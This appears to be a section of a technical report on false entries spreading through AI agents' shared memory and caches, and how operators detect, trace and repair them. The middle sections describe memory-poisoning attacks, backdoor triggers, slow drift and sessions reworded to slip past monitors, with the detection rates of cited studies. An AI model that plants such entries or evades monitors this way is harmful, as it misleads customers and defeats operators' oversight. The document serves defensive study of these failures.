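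Reviewers may also consult the contaminated store. A reviewer who isn't sure of the refund period might search the shared knowledge base or ask the agent, and both would give 14 days. If reviewers then recognized only one error in a hundred instead of one in ten, the platform would wait 50 days for its first flag, and a single company would wait about five and a half years. If every reviewer relied on the store, p would be zero, and extra review would not help. A language model that reviews answers has the same weakness if it checks facts against that store. Reviewers therefore need a separate source, such as the policy on the company's own website.

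Choosing which answers to review can help more than reviewing more of them. If refusals make up a tenth of all answers and staff review only refusals, they can check 10% of refusals instead of 1%. The first flag then comes after 100 wrong answers on average, or half a day across the platform. However, the operator would have to guess in advance that the errors are in refusals.

### Attacks that look normal at every step

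An automatic monitor can check every answer instead of 1%, but many monitors evaluate each step or conversation separately. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied what such checks miss by examining 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The colleague describes the results in an article republished by Stuff, a technology site.

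The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. A backdoor is a planted entry that takes effect only when a certain cue appears, while slow drift changes the agent's behaviour gradually. Checks of individual steps could miss these two types until their effects appeared in later interactions.

The article compares a backdoor to a line that somebody secretly adds to an employee's notebook: "Requests from this person have already been approved." The employee may complete several unrelated tasks correctly before that person makes a request, so a check right after the line was added would find nothing wrong with the employee's work. With slow drift, each step probably looks acceptable because it differs so little from the one before.

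Some attacks also appeared riskier at one stage and less risky at the next, but eventually succeeded. A monitor that stops tracking an agent when its risk score falls could therefore miss them. The researchers recommend following an agent's behaviour over many interactions. They explain how single-step checks fail but give no detection rates.

The refund note works much like a backdoor, although nobody designed it as one. It causes no errors while the agent serves the shoe retailer under its original policy, but a refund question from another company's customer triggers it.

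Checking notes as they enter the store also misses some contamination. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) found that such checks admit records that seem harmless and cause damage only later, when a trigger appears or when the agent retrieves them together with other records. For example, the refund note and a second note advising agents not to reopen refund disputes might each pass a check alone, but the refund note would do more harm when retrieved with the second.

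### How much monitors catch

Pinjari (2026), in *AgentDrift*, measured how well a simple statistical detector recognises attacks from surface features of an agent's activity. It caught 55.4% of attacks overall, but only 23.1% of those in which the agent carried out the planted instruction after a delay, and 8.2% of those that took over only part of the agent's work. A language model may not be a reliable replacement, since the one Pinjari used to screen the test data was fooled by harmless examples designed to be difficult.

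A monitor that reads many conversations together might be expected to do better. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with 26 simulated attacks, each spread over many sessions. One monitor judged each session separately, another read the whole log at once, and the last read a selection of up to 50 messages that a program had ranked as most informative. All three used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second version of the test, another model had reworded sessions so that they looked harmless when read alone. The last column shows false alarms in 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks:

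| What the monitor read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The fall from 26 to 14 is partly a result of the test design, because the attacks were reworded to evade the monitor that read single sessions. But the monitor that read the whole log caught fewer attacks too, and its drop was almost as large even though the rewording didn't target it. The logs fitted easily into the model's context window, yet it still missed attacks among the ordinary messages. It caught five reworded attacks that the single-session monitor missed, and missed six that the single-session monitor caught. An operator could run both monitors to catch more attacks, but would also get more false alarms.

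The test was small and used one family of models, so the ranking matters more than the exact rates. Accidental contamination may be harder to catch than these attacks, because the monitors looked for requests that broke an agent's rules, and a support agent is allowed to quote a refund period.

Detection can be much easier if the monitor can see what the agent reads from memory. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks that use a false memory to make an agent send information out by email. For the attack to succeed, the agent must look up the planted fact before it sends the email. A simple rule based on that order had an AUC of 0.956, and a classifier using 19 features of the agent's activity reached 0.990. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case,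 so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The rule works only when the agent reads memory through a visible tool call. If the surrounding program adds memories to the prompt automatically, as Strands Agents can, there is no call for the monitor to detect. The order of steps wouldn't reveal the refund note either, because the agent also searches its memory before giving correct answers.

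All these figures measure whether a monitor catches an attack in a prepared test, not how long it would take to catch one on a platform where nobody knows anything is wrong.

### Recording who wrote a note and who read it

To trace a wrong refusal back to the refund note, the operator needs the note's provenance and a record of every later read. The provenance could name the agent and session that wrote the note, the shoe retailer, and the version of the retailer's policy the agent had looked up. The record of each later read would include the time, the company being served, and the answer that followed.

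An ordinary log lists events in order without connecting them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes an agent that opens a web page and later sends an email. The log shows both events, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. In the refund case, a log might show that the agent searched its memory and then refused, but not where it got the number 14.

The survey therefore proposes recording an agent's work as a graph, with links that show which items led to which others. It separates influence from support, because a false memory can cause an action without being good evidence for it. On the support platform, the note would have an influence link to the wrong refusal. The furniture company's policy would have a contradiction link to the refusal, even if the agent had never opened the policy. An investigator who looked only for the document that best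 matched the answer could easily confuse the two kinds of link.

Even a complete list of the memories an agent read doesn't show which one changed its answer. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved several memories, including a harmless one that looked suspicious and a normal-looking one that directed the payment to an attacker. Only neutralising the normal-looking memory prevented the harm, so a scan for suspicious text would have flagged the wrong one.

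The more reliable method is to rerun the task without one memory and see whether the outcome changes, but each memory needs its own run. If the agent retrieves five memories per answer, testing every answer would take six times as many runs. Testing only flagged answers would add few runs, but it requires a log of exactly which memories the agent received.

Records of reads can also reveal a problem before anyone complains. The operator could search regularly for notes that an agent wrote while serving one company and read while serving another. The refund note would appear in the first search after the furniture company's agent retrieved it. Many useful shared notes would appear too, so somebody would still have to check the results, but this takes much less work than reading every answer. A semantic cache needs the same records for its entries.

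According to the survey, detailed records cost more to store, make logging more complicated and expose more private information. Less detailed records are cheaper but may leave out the memory that caused an error. A log of every read on the support platform would contain questions from all 40 companies' customers, so it would need the same separation between companies as the memory store. Operators should keep the record of a note's origin for as long as the note itself. If logs expire after 30 days and an agent first uses a note after 60, the record of its origin will be gone when the first wrong answer appears.

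According to the survey, none of the benchmarks in its catalogue tests such tracing along the complete chain from source to outcome, and few systems protect their records against later changes.

### Few reports of real cases

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a false statement stored for one company reached another company's customers through an agent's shared memory or cache. Incident databases may include smaller cases recorded as something else, such as a wrong chatbot answer.

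None of the closest known incidents shows false information spreading between customers through agents' shared memory or caches. PixelLeak's bad procedure stayed inside one software vendor, Check Point's ChatGPT channel carried no false facts, and the promotional prompts that Microsoft found each targeted one person's assistant. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but that figure covers agent damage in general and doesn't show how often shared memory was responsible.

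One explanation is that the problem is still rare. ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to one account, and an operator has to choose to pool notes or answers between companies. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. Cemri and colleagues, cited by Ahad and colleagues, sorted more than 1,600 records of failures in teams of agents into 14 types, none of which was deliberate memory poisoning.

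The other explanation is that people rarely recognise contamination when it happens. Kasabji also points out that an attack through an ordinary web page or email may leave no malware or stolen password for security staff to find, and an accident leaves even less evidence. Somebody who sorts failures by what went wrong in the conversation would probably file the refund error as a wrong answer, whatever its cause. Glow could find the leaked screenshots because they were on public web pages, but nobody outside the support platform can search its vector store. The law often requires companies to report leaks of personal data, but a shop that wrongly refuses a refund usually has no legal duty to explain how its agent went wrong.

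The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that contamination is rare. Suppose each affected platform has a 5% chance of ever producing a public report. With ten affected platforms, the chance of no reports at all would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Each explanation probably fits a different kind of store. Contamination between companies may well be uncommon. Within a company, colleagues often share an agent on purpose, and errors like those in Yang and colleagues' experiments probably happen much more often than they are publicly reported.

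An operator could test its own platform with two invented companies. It would store a harmless false rule while serving one company, ask the other company's agent a question the rule applies to, and measure how long reviewers take to flag the answer.

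## Removing a false entry and everything derived from it

Suppose a reviewer traces a wrong refusal to the note "refunds close after 14 days", and the platform's operator deletes the note. Agents have relied on it for weeks, and the store still holds a dozen saved refusals, a second note that reads "we accept returns for two weeks" and a merged lesson that refunds usually close after 14 days. The semantic cache also holds three refusals as answers to common questions. The next furniture shopper who asks for a refund after 20 days could get a wrong answer from any of these 17 items.

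Deleting one entry can be enough if agents haven't built on it. When Gao deleted a planted record and repeated the request, the agent behaved normally again in more than 90% of cases. But the test repeated the same request, so it doesn't show what happens after weeks of use. A full repair on the support platform has six steps:

1. Stop agents from reading the note and anything that may depend on it, including cached answers.
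2. Find everything that came from it.
3. Delete those items or derive them again from correct sources.
4. Keep the items that have independent support.
5. Test that the claim doesn't return.
6. Tell the affected companies.

### Withdraw first, rebuild later

If the operator fixes the 17 items one at a time, agents can keep reading the others and writing new notes from them. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, therefore withdraw all of them before repairing any. The set to withdraw is

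C(F) = Reach(F)

where F is the set of faulty items and Reach follows the recorded links from each item to whatever an agent produced from it. The system then rebuilds what it can from valid sources. A rebuilt item returns to use only if it passes a check and the system has also repaired every withdrawn item it depends on.

After researchers deleted or corrected a source or changed a tool, six existing memory systems, including Mem0, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to agents. *MEMOREPAIR* left 0% available, but this follows from the design, because the researchers supplied a complete record of which items were derived from which.

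The system did not rebuild most of the withdrawn items. After corrections, it rebuilt 45% of the candidates for repair in one test and 33% in the other. After deletions, it rebuilt 22% and 5%, since many items could not be derived without the deleted source. Losing old refusals would do a support platform little harm, but losing a working procedure that depended on the same note would be a problem.

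### Finding what came from the note

An operator with good provenance logs can follow the links from a false entry to everything derived from it. Without those logs, the operator has to search for related text, which can miss saved refusals. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether deleted facts could still be recovered from the memories that remained after a cleanup. Facts that depended on a chain of relations were the easiest to recover in 12 of 16 configurations. The memories that made this possible contained the names of the right people and companies but did not share the wording of the deletion request, which may be why searches missed them.

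Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, avoid the search by encrypting memories. The key for each memory depends on the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote that memory. Destroying one key therefore makes that memory and all later memories whose keys depend on it unreadable, even in backups that nobody has located. They wanted to erase private data, so they planted secrets in conversations, deleted the original messages and simulated the theft of all files and current keys. With the largest model they tested, the thief recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had a separate key, and none with the linked keys. They also found that Mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into a history table.

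Their method erases many harmless memories too, because it treats everything in the model's input as a source. If a memory had f sources and the operator deletes a random share p of all sources, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, 96% of memories should survive when f = 4, and 27% when f = 130. Measured losses were close to these predictions. Deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of memories written from four messages at a time and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. Deriving the lost memories again restored the quality of answers and required one model call per affected session or window. Later repairs are therefore much cheaper when agents write notes from short passages.

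No method can follow links that were never recorded. *Always-On Agents* points out that a system that condenses many records into a summary may already have destroyed the information a later repair would need.

### Keeping what has other support

Some items derived from the false note may still be right. Suppose a shopper asked the furniture company for a refund after 45 days, and the agent read both the false note and the company's 30-day policy before refusing. The refusal was correct, and the policy supports it without the note.

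*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that traces everything that may depend on a known false memory, then keeps a step if at least one of its sources is outside that group. A dozen wrong refusals derived from the false memory therefore can't count as support for one another. The system deletes the false memory, blocks unsupported items from use and repeats only the steps needed for a new answer.

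The researchers tested it with GPT-4o on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support, with the false memories identified in advance. To see whether an error came back, they repeated the last request with a fresh agent and the repaired store:

| Repair method | Correct new answer | Error came back | Good memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
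| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but repeating every repeatable step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

The second column of results counts only cases in which the first repair worked. Rollback gave the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of them went wrong again. For outdated memories, such as a refund period that a company has since changed, 78.1% went wrong again. Repeating more of the work prevented most relapses but needed about four times as many model calls, which seems worthwhile for an error that has reached 40 companies.

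The test provides little evidence about cleaning up derived notes, though, because 141 of the 143 derived memories that the system considered had other support, and it blocked none. The good results came mainly from deleting the known false memories and redoing the work that had produced them. The support check is also lenient, because one unaffected source is enough even if it supports only part of a claim. On 50 tasks adapted from another benchmark, most with several false memories, rollback corrected 68.0% of answers, compared with 54.0% for the next best method.

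### Deriving the right answer again

Noticing that a stored item is out of date doesn't mean that the model can correct it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure the two abilities separately. For the items whose correct value has changed,

accuracy = (1 − m) × r + m × a

where m is the share of changes that the memory missed, r is the share of re-derived items that are right, and a is the share of missed items that are right anyway.

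The researchers simulated a year of emails, meetings, tasks and other records for one person and had a model derive 48 items from them. Most were facts the model could read directly, such as an employer. Six required a calculation, such as the person's "important contacts", defined as those with a certain number of recent meetings. The researchers then changed or deleted records, or changed the definitions.

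After a definition changed, a memory system that never marked items as outdated was right on 7.5% of the calculated items whose values had changed. A system that caught nearly every change and had the small model Qwen3.5-9B recalculate the items was right on only 6.7%, because the model usually got the calculation wrong. Four small open models recalculated at most 25% of such items correctly, while an exact program got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% when it saw every relevant record, but it used up to 44,357 tokens per item.

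A model can read a refund period directly from a record, and even Qwen got 89.1% of such items right after records changed. A lesson about what most of the 40 companies do has to be calculated, so a program should recompute it. The program also has to run at the right times. A memory that tracked only the records the model had cited missed 16.9% of changed items after record changes and 32.4% after new definitions, mostly because relevant records arrived later. On the platform, such a memory could fail to update the lesson when a forty-first company joined.

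The agent could also store no derived facts and read the source each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these approaches using intensive-care records and two models with 7 billion parameters. After a document was withdrawn or replaced, the agent had to list the patient's medications. It worked from a memory with only the affected items repaired, from a completely rebuilt memory, or from the current documents.

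With short records, the repair alone used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding. But when Chu counted all the work, including the first extraction of facts, the memory with local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the documents. When extra documents lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens on average than rereading after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models cut some extractions short. Rereading only the documents the task was allowed to use took the fewest tokens at every length.

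All the methods had removed the withdrawn drugs, and none listed one in 288 uses. The methods differed more when Chu replaced a prescription with one of a different strength. Agents that reread the documents gave the new strength for all 13 patients with both models, compared with 8 or 9 patients after repair or rebuilding. Every time an agent left out the new strength, it was in the prompt. But rereading had no significant advantage when the agent also had to keep every other medication.

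The models and samples were small, but the cost result makes sense for refunds. A company's refund policy is usually short, so the agent should read it for each case and store at most a link to it.

### Testing whether the repair worked

A repair can fail by leaving false content behind, by deleting good content or by letting the error return. PurgeBench, a test described in the *memorywire* paper, combines all three in one score. It plants 30 malicious entries of five kinds, called direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural, and runs a cleanup. The score is

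RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

where ER measures how much of the false content the cleanup removed, UR how much usefulness the memory retained, and RR how well it resisted the error's return. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. For example, with ER = 0.9, UR = 0.6 and RR = 0.8, the harmonic mean is 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72 and the score is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero.

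The best of seven procedures, which used provenance to delete every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. A content scanner from OWASP scored 0.036 because it looked for suspicious commands and exposed secrets, while most of the planted entries read like ordinary facts. The paper concludes that provenance and rollback work better than scanning, though it reports no separate score for rollback. The result needs an independent test because the same researcher built both the benchmark and the memory format whose provenance field the best procedure used.

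In an entangled entry, a malicious instruction sits inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed these entries without also deleting good memories, and the paper's recovery tool sets them aside for a person to review. The refund note also came from a trusted source, so the operator would have to use the note's own identifier and links to delete it.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could clean their own memories, running 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked the agent in general terms to clean up, without naming the bad entry. On average, agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, kept every required good memory in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

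With the same memory system, A-MEM, the agent program OpenClaw repaired 88–93% of cases, depending on the model, while Hermes repaired 21–49%. An operator therefore can't judge a cleanup by the memory product alone, and should check both whether the bad note is gone and which good notes have disappeared.

On the support platform, the operator could ask each company's agent whether a customer can get a refund after 20 days and compare the answers with that company's policy. It should repeat the test after the agents next condense their records into lessons, because they can derive a deleted rule again from old cases.

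### Holding back actions

Correcting an agent's memory doesn't undo a payment or email the agent has already sent. *MemTX* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) therefore treats a new memory as provisional until it passes checks on its evidence, dates, conflicts and sources. Suppose an agent looks up an order and notes that it qualifies for a refund. While that note is unconfirmed, the system blocks the refund and any other irreversible action. The agent must confirm or withdraw the note before trying again.

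If a confirmed belief later proves wrong, the system withdraws it and the beliefs derived from it, and sets aside summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them. It schedules corrections for actions that can be reversed and records those that can't as harm already done.

*MemTX* compares its method with eight others on 90 cases, using five models. Its method completed the most tasks with four of the models and roughly tied with the best alternative on GPT-5.5 (75.6% against 77.8%). In 24 further refund episodes, it was the only method that caused no harmful action with any model. On 56 harder cases, it succeeded 87.5–92.9% of the time with four models, while no alternative exceeded 76.8%. But every method failed every case in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. When an agent did not declare where the text came from, the system had no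 link to check.

*MemTX* would probably not stop the wrong refusals, because the note comes from a reliable source and a refusal requires no irreversible tool call. It would be more useful against the opposite error, in which an agent pays refunds that a company doesn't owe.

### Backups and expiry dates

Restoring a backup avoids the search for derived items, because a copy from before the false note can't contain anything that came from it. But restoring also deletes everything agents have saved since that copy was made. If the note is 60 days old and the platform saves 1,000 notes a day, restoring the last clean backup discards about 60,000 notes to remove 18 items. The operator must also know when the note first appeared, or the backup may contain it too.

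Restoring only some records can also leave the store inconsistent. One memory update may change several physical records, such as versions and pointers, and a rollback has to restore all of them together. *MemTxn* (2026), a different system from *MemTX*, addresses this problem. On the platform, the rollback would also have to cover the semantic cache, which could otherwise keep returning old refusals after the vector store was clean.

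Some systems keep old versions of each memory and mark which one is current. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one that normally excludes outdated versions from searches but keeps them for audits. Keeping old versions lets an operator reverse one change without losing the others, but the operator still has to find the affected memories.

Expiry dates can remove a false note without anyone having to identify it first. The format described in *memorywire* can remove memories by age, by low confidence or by how long they have gone unread. Age limits delete correct notes along with false ones, and they act slowly. A note that causes 200 wrong answers a day and expires after 30 days can still cause 6,000. Removing unread notes works less well, because it never removes a false note that agents use every day. Copies can also outlast the original unless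 they inherit its expiry date.

An agent may also omit the expiry date when it writes the note. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a document contains a payment instruction valid until 30 June. The agent stores the instruction without that date and, on 13 July, sends a payment to an obsolete account.

| Method | What it loses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair | Items that it can't rebuild | Copies without recorded links |
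| Restoring a backup | Everything learned since the backup | Errors older than the backup, and caches outside it |
| Expiry dates | Correct notes that reach the limit | Errors before the limit, and copies with later dates |

Targeted repair is the best choice when the links from each entry to whatever was derived from it are reliable. Restoring a backup makes more sense soon after a large attack, when little useful work would be lost. Expiry dates are a sensible addition for facts that change, but they work too slowly to be the main remedy.

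### Copies in other companies' stores

None of these experiments repaired separate stores belonging to different companies. On the support platform, the furniture company's agent may have read the shared note and saved a refusal in the company's own store. The operator may have no right to search that store, and the company may have its own backups and deletion rules. If the company has exported its memories to another product, the links may be gone. In the *MemShift* tests, later changes went undetected when a memory was exported without its tracking information.

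The operator could keep a separate index that records only item identifiers and the links between them. The operator could then tell each store which items to withdraw without showing one company another's text. The index would still reveal which companies' notes had influenced those of other companies, so it would need strict access controls.

Merged notes are harder to remove because removing one company's contribution can affect all the others. Suppose a lesson combines one note from each of 40 companies, and companies later withdraw 1% of their notes at random. Under the strict rule used by Ameur and colleagues, a lesson becomes unreadable when any of its source notes is withdrawn, so about 33% of such lessons (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) would become unreadable. The operator could rebuild them from the remaining notes only if it had kept those notes and still had permission to use them.

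The operator also has to tell the companies what happened. If the error caused 1,000 wrong answers before anyone noticed, as in the earlier calculation, each of the 40 companies has an average of 25 shoppers to contact. The records of reads should show which conversations used the note or something derived from it. Without these records, the operator could only ask all 40 companies to recheck every refund they had refused since the note was written. Each company needs a list of its affected conversations, the dates and the correct policy, so that it can offer the refunds it owes. The operator doesn't need to name the shoe retailer as the source of the rule, and doing so could reveal another customer's business.
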